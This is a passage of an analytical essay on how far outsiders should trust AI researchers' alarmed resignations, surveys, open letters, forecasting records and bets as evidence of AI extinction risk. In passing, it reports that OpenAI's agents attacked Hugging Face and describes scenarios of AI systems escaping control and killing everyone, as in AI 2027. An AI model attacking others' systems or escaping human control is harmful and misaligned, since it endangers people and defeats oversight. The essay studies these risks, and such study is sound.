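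Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, has sponsored the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, refers to AI companies' "alleged use" of severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to the government. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it remained pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

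California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, bars developers from using any policy or contract that prevents employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The California Labor Code's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in losses.

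Legislators removed contractors from the California law's whistleblower protections, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, so a researcher in a company's London office may have no protection.

Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois passed a similar law in July that takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois law will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system and give employees monthly updates on their reports. New York's law on advanced AI has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier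 AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's law protects reports to managers with authority over the matter, authorized investigators, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but not reports to journalists or the public. An engineer who discovers that a company has hidden a dangerous test result can therefore report it to one of those managers or officials with legal protection. A researcher who posts a forecast of extinction on X, as Coxon did, is not making the kind of report the law describes.

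Laws like this could therefore leave outsiders with less information even as officials learn more, because some people who would once have resigned in public may report privately and keep their jobs. Starting in 2027, outsiders will get some of that information from annual summaries of whistleblower reports, which California's attorney general must publish, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Those summaries could show whether reports are becoming more common, but they won't count resignations.

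### Who is heard

To be heard, a resignation also has to interest reporters and their readers. Lambert compares the AI researchers who had warned of danger for years to people striking matches on damp ground. He argues that Coxon's warning spread because events such as the attack on Hugging Face had made the public more anxious, and because fear makes a simple, compelling story. If he is right, the amount of coverage in September 2026 is better evidence about the audience than about how many researchers were worried.

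News coverage exaggerates alarm among researchers because it mostly leaves out those who think the danger is small and keep working. Contracts and shares hide alarm by discouraging worried researchers from speaking. Fame also affects who is heard, and probably helps explain why Sutskever's exit drew more attention than Krueger's.

Because the press can choose from so many people, the existence of an alarming resignation is very weak evidence. Suppose that 5,000 researchers work in the industry, and that 0.3% of them resign in public alarm each year if R is true and 0.1% if it is false. Outsiders should then expect about 15 such resignations a year if R is true and five if it is false. The chance of at least one is nearly 100% if R is true and 99.3% if it is false. An outsider who learns only that somebody has resigned in alarm should apply a likelihood ratio of about 1.007, not 3.

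Outsiders can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance whom to watch. An outsider who chose to watch Christiano when he joined the board that controls OpenAI, and later saw him resign in alarm, could use the full ratio of 3 if these rates applied to him, because the press would not have selected him. If he stayed, the outsider would have to count that too, though at the same rates a year of staying would hardly change the odds.

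## What expert surveys show that departures do not

An outsider who reads about Coxon learns that one researcher was worried enough to leave his job, but not how many of his peers think he is wrong. A survey can help with that. Its organizers choose whom to ask before they know anyone's views, so they know how many people they approached. They also hear from researchers who see little danger and would not make the news by saying so.

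### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results in the longest-running series of this kind. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The organizers randomly assign respondents different versions of the question, including one about human inability to control AI and, since 2023, one limited to the next 100 years.

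In a separate question, respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The effects range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the medians for the worst outcomes.

| What respondents estimated | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
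| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% | 5% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% |

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For 2023, AI Impacts widened the pool and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction a probability of at least 10%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Even among the many respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

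AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organizers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

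Almost half the respondents therefore put the risk below 10%. Outsiders can't learn this from any number of resignations, and they can't learn how weakly fear is tied to views on policy either. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least a third of those who put the risk at 10% or more did not choose a slower pace.

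### How wording moves the answers

Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused extinction overall. Yet its median estimate was higher in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups' medians are inconsistent with each other. Perhaps mentioning loss of control gave people a specific scenario to imagine.

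The 2023 answers conflict in another way. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that when respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave the worst one 9% on average. But the mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile because the organizers gave extinction as their example of an extremely bad outcome.

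Forecasts of when AI will reach human level vary even more. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. By the 2024 survey, that date had moved to 2042. But when the organizers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi argued that contradictions like these in the 2023 results showed that respondents had not thought hard about their answers.

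An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which AI Impacts acknowledges, raises a more serious doubt. The researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The extinction estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers would react the same way, a 5% answer might mean little more than "unlikely".

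AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. It adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas their numbers should be much lower if reflection exposed the mistake. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't make the numbers precise. An outsider can safely conclude that many AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but shouldn't rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

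The outcome is also vague, because the survey question covered both human extinction and permanent disempowerment. Headlines in January 2024 announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction may account for only a small part of respondents' estimates.

"Catastrophe" can mean something much milder still. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave catastrophic harm at least a 10% chance within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But they counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so their estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

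Researchers who answer in their own words rarely mention extinction. When a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. A member of the team, writing in RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes sorting thousands of answers by hand and finding worries that were more immediate and more social. AI Impacts points out that the survey's response rate was only 4%. The result doesn't contradict the 51%, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation or surveillance. Most people who resign over extinction are presumably among the few for whom it is the main concern.

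### Who answers

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't reply. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the others, they could make up 51% of the respondents but only about 26% of the people invited.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. It offered respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher risk estimates when they did, so their lower response rate would bias the result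 towards lower risk.

The check on people who had thought little about the subject is the most persuasive, because they are unlikely to have answered out of fear. But if experts who have barely considered a question give the same median answer as the rest, their agreement may reflect a commonly repeated figure more than knowledge of the danger.

Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. Attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the general question before it began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The change in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but self-selection probably explains much of it. Researchers who resign in public are at least as self-selected.

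Staff at the leading AI companies are harder to survey. Portfolio notes that they are probably underrepresented in the 2024 results, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the names of people to survey. Nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of them.

After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But Palisade found its interviewees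 through its own contacts, and it admits that they aren't representative and include a disproportionate number of safety researchers. The interviews are therefore useful for the reasons people gave, but they don't show how common each estimate is among lab staff.

### Free answers and uncertain expertise

Survey respondents lose nothing by entering 50% instead of 1%, but they have little reason to lie, because readers can't see who gave which answer. A few might exaggerate to influence policy, but they would have little effect on the results. If 50 of the 1,489 respondents had written 100% when they believed 10%, the mean would have risen by three percentage points and the median would barely have moved.

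Carelessness is a bigger problem in surveys than dishonesty. A respondent spends about 15 minutes on the whole survey, while someone deciding whether to give up a career has good reason to think about the danger for weeks. Thinking for longer makes a careless answer less likely, though it doesn't guarantee a better one, as McPherson's forecasts showed.

Publishing at an AI conference also shows that someone understands the technology, but it doesn't show that they can judge whether it will kill people. By one account, most experts don't know even the basic arguments. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey in which only 21% of AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves. Experts who knew AI safety theory were more worried.

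The article is a second-hand source, and the pattern has two plausible explanations. Studying the arguments may convince people of the danger, or people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to study them. If the second explanation is right, outsiders would be wrong to treat the worried experts as simply better informed.

Some experts think nobody can give a meaningful estimate. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little was known to put a number on the risk, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Organizers who report only a median leave out the third group, whose answer may be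 the most accurate.

Selection into the field affects surveys as well as departures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Surveys also can't show which respondents forecast well, which is one reason to compare survey results with those of forecasting panels that track their members' accuracy.

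### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Signing an open letter falls between answering a survey and resigning. Signers reveal their names to their employers and the public, which survey respondents don't have to do, but they keep their jobs.

"Pacing the Frontier" is a request by AI employees for a way to slow the field if necessary. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed, according to Nolan (2026). Willison (2026) listed Pachocki and Sutskever among the signers.

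A junior researcher at OpenAI probably risked little by signing the letter, because senior people like Pachocki signed it too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had also said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development". Signing a letter in line with the boss's views is weaker evidence of conviction than signing one that might end a career.

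For the letter, we can roughly count both who signed and who didn't. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces figures that Andrew Trask compiled on the first evening from the letter's website and LinkedIn. By his count, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees had signed (9.8%), along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google DeepMind and related parts of Google. Since LinkedIn headcounts include sales and office staff, the share among researchers was probably higher.

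These percentages don't measure how many employees are worried, because the letter has no place for people to record a refusal. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, been on holiday, disliked petitions or feared their managers. If 3% of unworried staff at Anthropic would sign, perhaps because the request seemed harmless, then the share of staff who must be worried to produce a total of 9.8% depends on how readily worried staff sign.

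| Worried staff who sign | Share of all staff who are worried |
|---|---|
| 12% | 76% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 14% |

The letter is therefore compatible with almost any level of worry at Anthropic. It is better evidence that hundreds of employees at rival companies would accept a slowdown in some circumstances and don't mind their employers knowing. Even the threefold gap in signing between Anthropic and OpenAI might reflect how safe employees felt signing as much as what they believed.

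### What one more worried expert adds

Outsiders who know the survey results have already taken into account much of the worry that a departure reveals, so it is much harder for a departure to satisfy the novelty premise.

In the earlier example, 5% of worried experts leave in a year along with 1% of the others, and a departure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Now suppose that a perfect survey has already shown that exactly half of all experts are worried. The chance that a given expert leaves is

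0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.03

whether R is true or false. The ratio is 1, and the departure adds nothing. It was informative before only because it hinted at how many experts were worried, and the outsider now knows that.

No real survey is perfect, so some of the hint remains. If, after allowing for the flaws, the outsider thinks 50% of experts are worried if R is true and 45% if it is false, the ratio is 0.030/0.028, or about 1.07, which would raise an estimate of 5% to 5.3%.

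The discount applies only to outsiders who have already taken the survey into account. AI Impacts observes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Someone who believed that in September 2026 had a lot to learn from Coxon. But if they read the survey afterwards, it should change their beliefs less than it would have without him, because they would already know part of what it reports. Outsiders who adjust fully for the survey and again for every resignation are counting the same worry repeatedly.

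A survey can also go out of date. By September 2026 the AI Impacts answers were 21 months old and predated the attack on Hugging Face, so Coxon's departure might have been a sign that opinion had shifted. A new poll would be better evidence. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The sample is small and the question is new, so the poll can't show whether worry has grown.

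Some warnings are stronger than survey figures that look similar. Hubinger's figure of over 10% was for human extinction within a decade. The median in the 2024 survey was also 10%, but the question set no deadline and included disempowerment. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Neither man had to resign that week to say this, but an outsider who knows only the survey median can still learn from them that some prominent experts hold a more alarming view.

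A resignation can add evidence of how strongly someone holds a belief. If half the field put the risk at 10% or more but nobody ever gave up anything because of it, outsiders could reasonably suspect the numbers were idle guesses. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Bengio's change of field count against that suspicion. But a few such cases are enough to show that some experts mean what they say, so each further case adds less. These cases also can't show that the hundreds of survey respondents who entered similar figures hold their beliefs as strongly.

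A departing employee may also have private information that AI Impacts can't get by asking published researchers for a probability. Coxon's report that executives express fear in private is a modest example. Someone who already knows that half of surveyed researchers put the risk at 10% or more shouldn't be very surprised that executives are afraid too, but might be more surprised that they speak differently in public. If Coxon is right about that difference, outsiders should give less weight to a calm interview with the head of an AI company, even if their estimate of what experts believe doesn't change.

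## Track records and bets

Outsiders can learn about an expert's competence from past forecasts. If about 80% of the events an expert calls 80% likely happen, and about 10% of those the expert calls 10% likely, the expert's next estimate deserves some trust, even if the expert has never given up pay to act on it. A survey median gives careless and careful forecasters equal weight, and a resignation doesn't show how often the person who resigned has been right before.

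### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the most common way to score a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

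Statisticians call this rule proper because forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real opinion. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they say 100% to cause more alarm, they expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. In the cheap-talk model, by contrast, a biased expert could exaggerate without penalty. A scored expert who cares more about policy than about the score may still exaggerate, but this will eventually show in their record.

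The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts for about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that as a group they did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated trends. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain did not. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and the ones journalists consulted most tended to be the most overconfident.

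A researcher who resigns with a stark warning about one overriding danger resembles the experts who did badly in Tetlock's study. So does a famous executive who is sure that technology will solve everything.

In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who repeatedly outscored others, mostly on geopolitical questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study that found superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 cover a much longer period.

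### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century. The institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

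The superforecasters saw much less danger, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table gives each group's median, with the first two rows from the announcement and the last from the reference site Longterm Wiki. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
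| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Selection may explain some of the gap. A reader of the announcement, quoting the full report, wrote that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

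Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. These dangers have little in common technically, so worried and calm forecasters may differ partly in their general sense of how fragile the world is.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument changed few participants' minds. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by events. That is plausible, but it applies to confident sceptics as well. The pattern could also arise if the two sides agree about how AI will develop over a few years but disagree about what very powerful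 systems would eventually do. Participants blamed the stalemate on arguing in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

### The first results

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, much as in Tetlock's earlier study.

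Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. On this one question, those forecasts have Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

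Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where the experts' forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field. The four AI measures are also not independent tests, since the same improvements in language models drove them all.

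Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on extinction, and the most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. These results don't favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, or the reverse. This may be partly because the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the report that a reader quoted. If two people gave the same answers to every settled question, we can't use their scores to tell who is right about the rest.

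The institute has tried to find questions that would separate them. It asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. According to its summary, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

### Experts who expected too little of AI

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems,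 of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

The same thing happened on a broader measure, though less dramatically. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast for when was 2050.

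Published AI researchers' forecasts can be scored too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that respondents to the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate it fully. The same researchers gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment. Their error is a reason to distrust their sense of timing, and so to treat the 10% as less reliable, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

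### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his wealth when he left OpenAI, also has a forecasting record that outsiders can check. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of them completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the count is rough.

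Kokotajlo foresaw that companies would stop competing mainly on model size and let models work longer before answering. He also foresaw American limits on chip sales to China, but expected them two years later than they came. His worst misses were about industry and society. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, and AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate technological worlds for liberals and conservatives. In Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda and says he got lucky with some of the exact years.

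A forecast that becomes famous because it came true is subject to the same kind of selection effect as a resignation that makes the news. If 100 people had written such stories in 2021, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance of at least one success would have been 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). His next forecast was a fairer test because people were already watching him.

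That forecast was *AI 2027*, which he published with several co-authors in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research and, in one ending, kill everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of the story would take about three. The project was grading its own forecast, but it reported a shortfall and admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. Todd cites a later update that puts the pace at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

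This record is much better evidence of Kokotajlo's competence than his willingness to risk his equity. It gives outsiders good reason to listen to him about how capable AI will be in two years, but less reason to trust his estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

One argument for carrying the credit over is that the danger depends on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate as 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose an outsider accepts both figures, ignores anything in between, and thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance. The outsider's overall estimate is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If the outsider raises the 30%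 to 60% because of Kokotajlo's record, the estimate rises to 6.8%.

The failures of cautious forecasters also cast some doubt on their method. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that forecasters usually win by starting from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusting slightly. In AI, this may have done worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the claim that models keep improving as developers use more computing power. Low estimates of extinction risk often rely on nothing like it having happened before. The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in this explanation, but he also reports a rival one. Advances in AI tend to come together, so the many bad forecasts since 2022 may count as one mistake of the kind good forecasters sometimes make.

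But people who forecast the technology well have often misjudged its effects. Kokotajlo's propaganda forecast is one example. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 mostly junior forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for a research test and a mathematics test were almost exactly right. But they predicted about half of what AI companies actually earned, and about three times the actual number of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, which it did. Because they overestimated some changes and underestimated others, an outsider can't correct for these errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

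Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction itself. Christiano put the chance of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year. If a sceptic says 0.1%, a year without loss of control is evidence against Christiano's estimate, with a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.999, or about 0.96. Even ten such years, with a 4% risk in each, would lower the ratio only to about 0.67. People who are right about such a risk will usually have the same track record as people who imagine it.

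A good record in forecasting capabilities should therefore lead an outsider to expect powerful AI sooner. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control of that AI, and almost none about whether everyone would then die.

### Bets

Outsiders can infer someone's confidence more exactly from a bet than from a resignation letter, because a bet puts money on a stated proposition, with odds and a date. Miles Brundage, who left his policy job at OpenAI in October 2024, made a bet with Gary Marcus that December. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. If a dollar to either charity matters equally to Brundage, the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks the chance of AI doing at least eight of the tasks by then is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

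A bet has to be about something people can check, which may not be what they care about. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Prices fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Economists later found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900, so the result depended heavily on the decade. Metal prices were also not a good measure of famine. Bets on AI test scores are weak evidence about catastrophe for the same reason.

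A believer who won an ordinary bet on human extinction could never collect, so they would have no reason to accept one at any odds. The solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

How strongly the bet indicates that Yudkowsky believed in doom depends on how else he could have raised the money. Doubling $100 over 13 years is equivalent to paying about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. If he could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 instead of $200. An ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so that loan was the better deal however likely he thought the end was. If lenders would have charged more than 5.5% above inflation, Caplan's offer was the cheaper way to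 borrow, even if Yudkowsky thought there was no risk. The bet is evidence that he believed in doom only if he had no need to borrow and no cheaper way to do it. If he also valued a dollar in 2017 as much as one in 2030, he should have accepted only if he thought the chance of the end was above 50%.

Yudkowsky's motive for the bet was not straightforward either. Caplan had a long record of winning bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use it to keep the world from ending. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view, and the $100 stake was small enough that he could have bet as a joke.

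Larger prepaid bets are hard to arrange because the sceptic needs some assurance of repayment. If the believer sets money aside to provide it, they can't spend that money before the world ends, which was the point of the deal. The arrangement suits the few believers who are short of cash now but certain to be solvent later.

### Savings and market prices

Critics sometimes ask why people who expect catastrophe still pay into a pension. Most such people will probably need it. Suppose someone divides their wealth between spending before and after a dangerous period, earns no interest, and values each doubling of spending equally. If they expect to survive with probability s, they should spend a share 1/(1 + s) beforehand. With no danger, that share is 50%. A 15% chance of death raises it only to 54%, a difference an outsider would never notice in someone's bank account. A 70% chance raises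 it to 77%, so the critics have a stronger point about people as worried as Kokotajlo.

Some believers also have a reason to save more, because AI may make human labour worthless, and people who own shares would then live better than those who don't.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to whole markets in "AGI and the EMH" (2023). Investors would save less if they expected AI to kill everyone, because they would see less point in saving, or if they expected it to make everyone rich, because they would have plenty later. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract money. Long-term interest rates, after inflation, were low at the time, so the three concluded that markets expected neither outcome within about 30 years.

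In the simplest version of their model, each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds one percentage point to interest rates. If every investor shared Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade, rates would be about one point higher. A 14% risk spread over 30 years would add only half a point, and government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations can easily move rates by that much. Interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect disaster soon, but they can't rule out a risk most people would find intolerable.

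Outsiders can learn even less about extinction risk from share prices. Extinction would make all shares worthless, so fear of it gives investors no reason to prefer a chip maker to a food company. Nvidia's value of $5.3 trillion shows that investors expect it to sell many chips if they survive to collect the profits.

Defenders of market prices reply that somebody with better information would trade on it and push prices towards the truth. That works when a company is hiding losses, because the trader makes money when the news comes out. But a trader who correctly predicts extinction can profit only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Anyone who expects extinction to come without much warning has no reason to make the trade, so prices don't reflect what they know.

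## How audiences respond to experts' personal sacrifices

Few people who read about Coxon's resignation will have checked his forecasting record or worked out a likelihood ratio. Psychologists and economists have studied how people respond when a speaker makes a sacrifice or does something surprising, mostly in experiments about the environment. Their results show what persuades people, which may differ from what ought to persuade them. None of the experiments below tests a resignation, but several test acts that resemble one in some respect.

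### Credibility-enhancing displays

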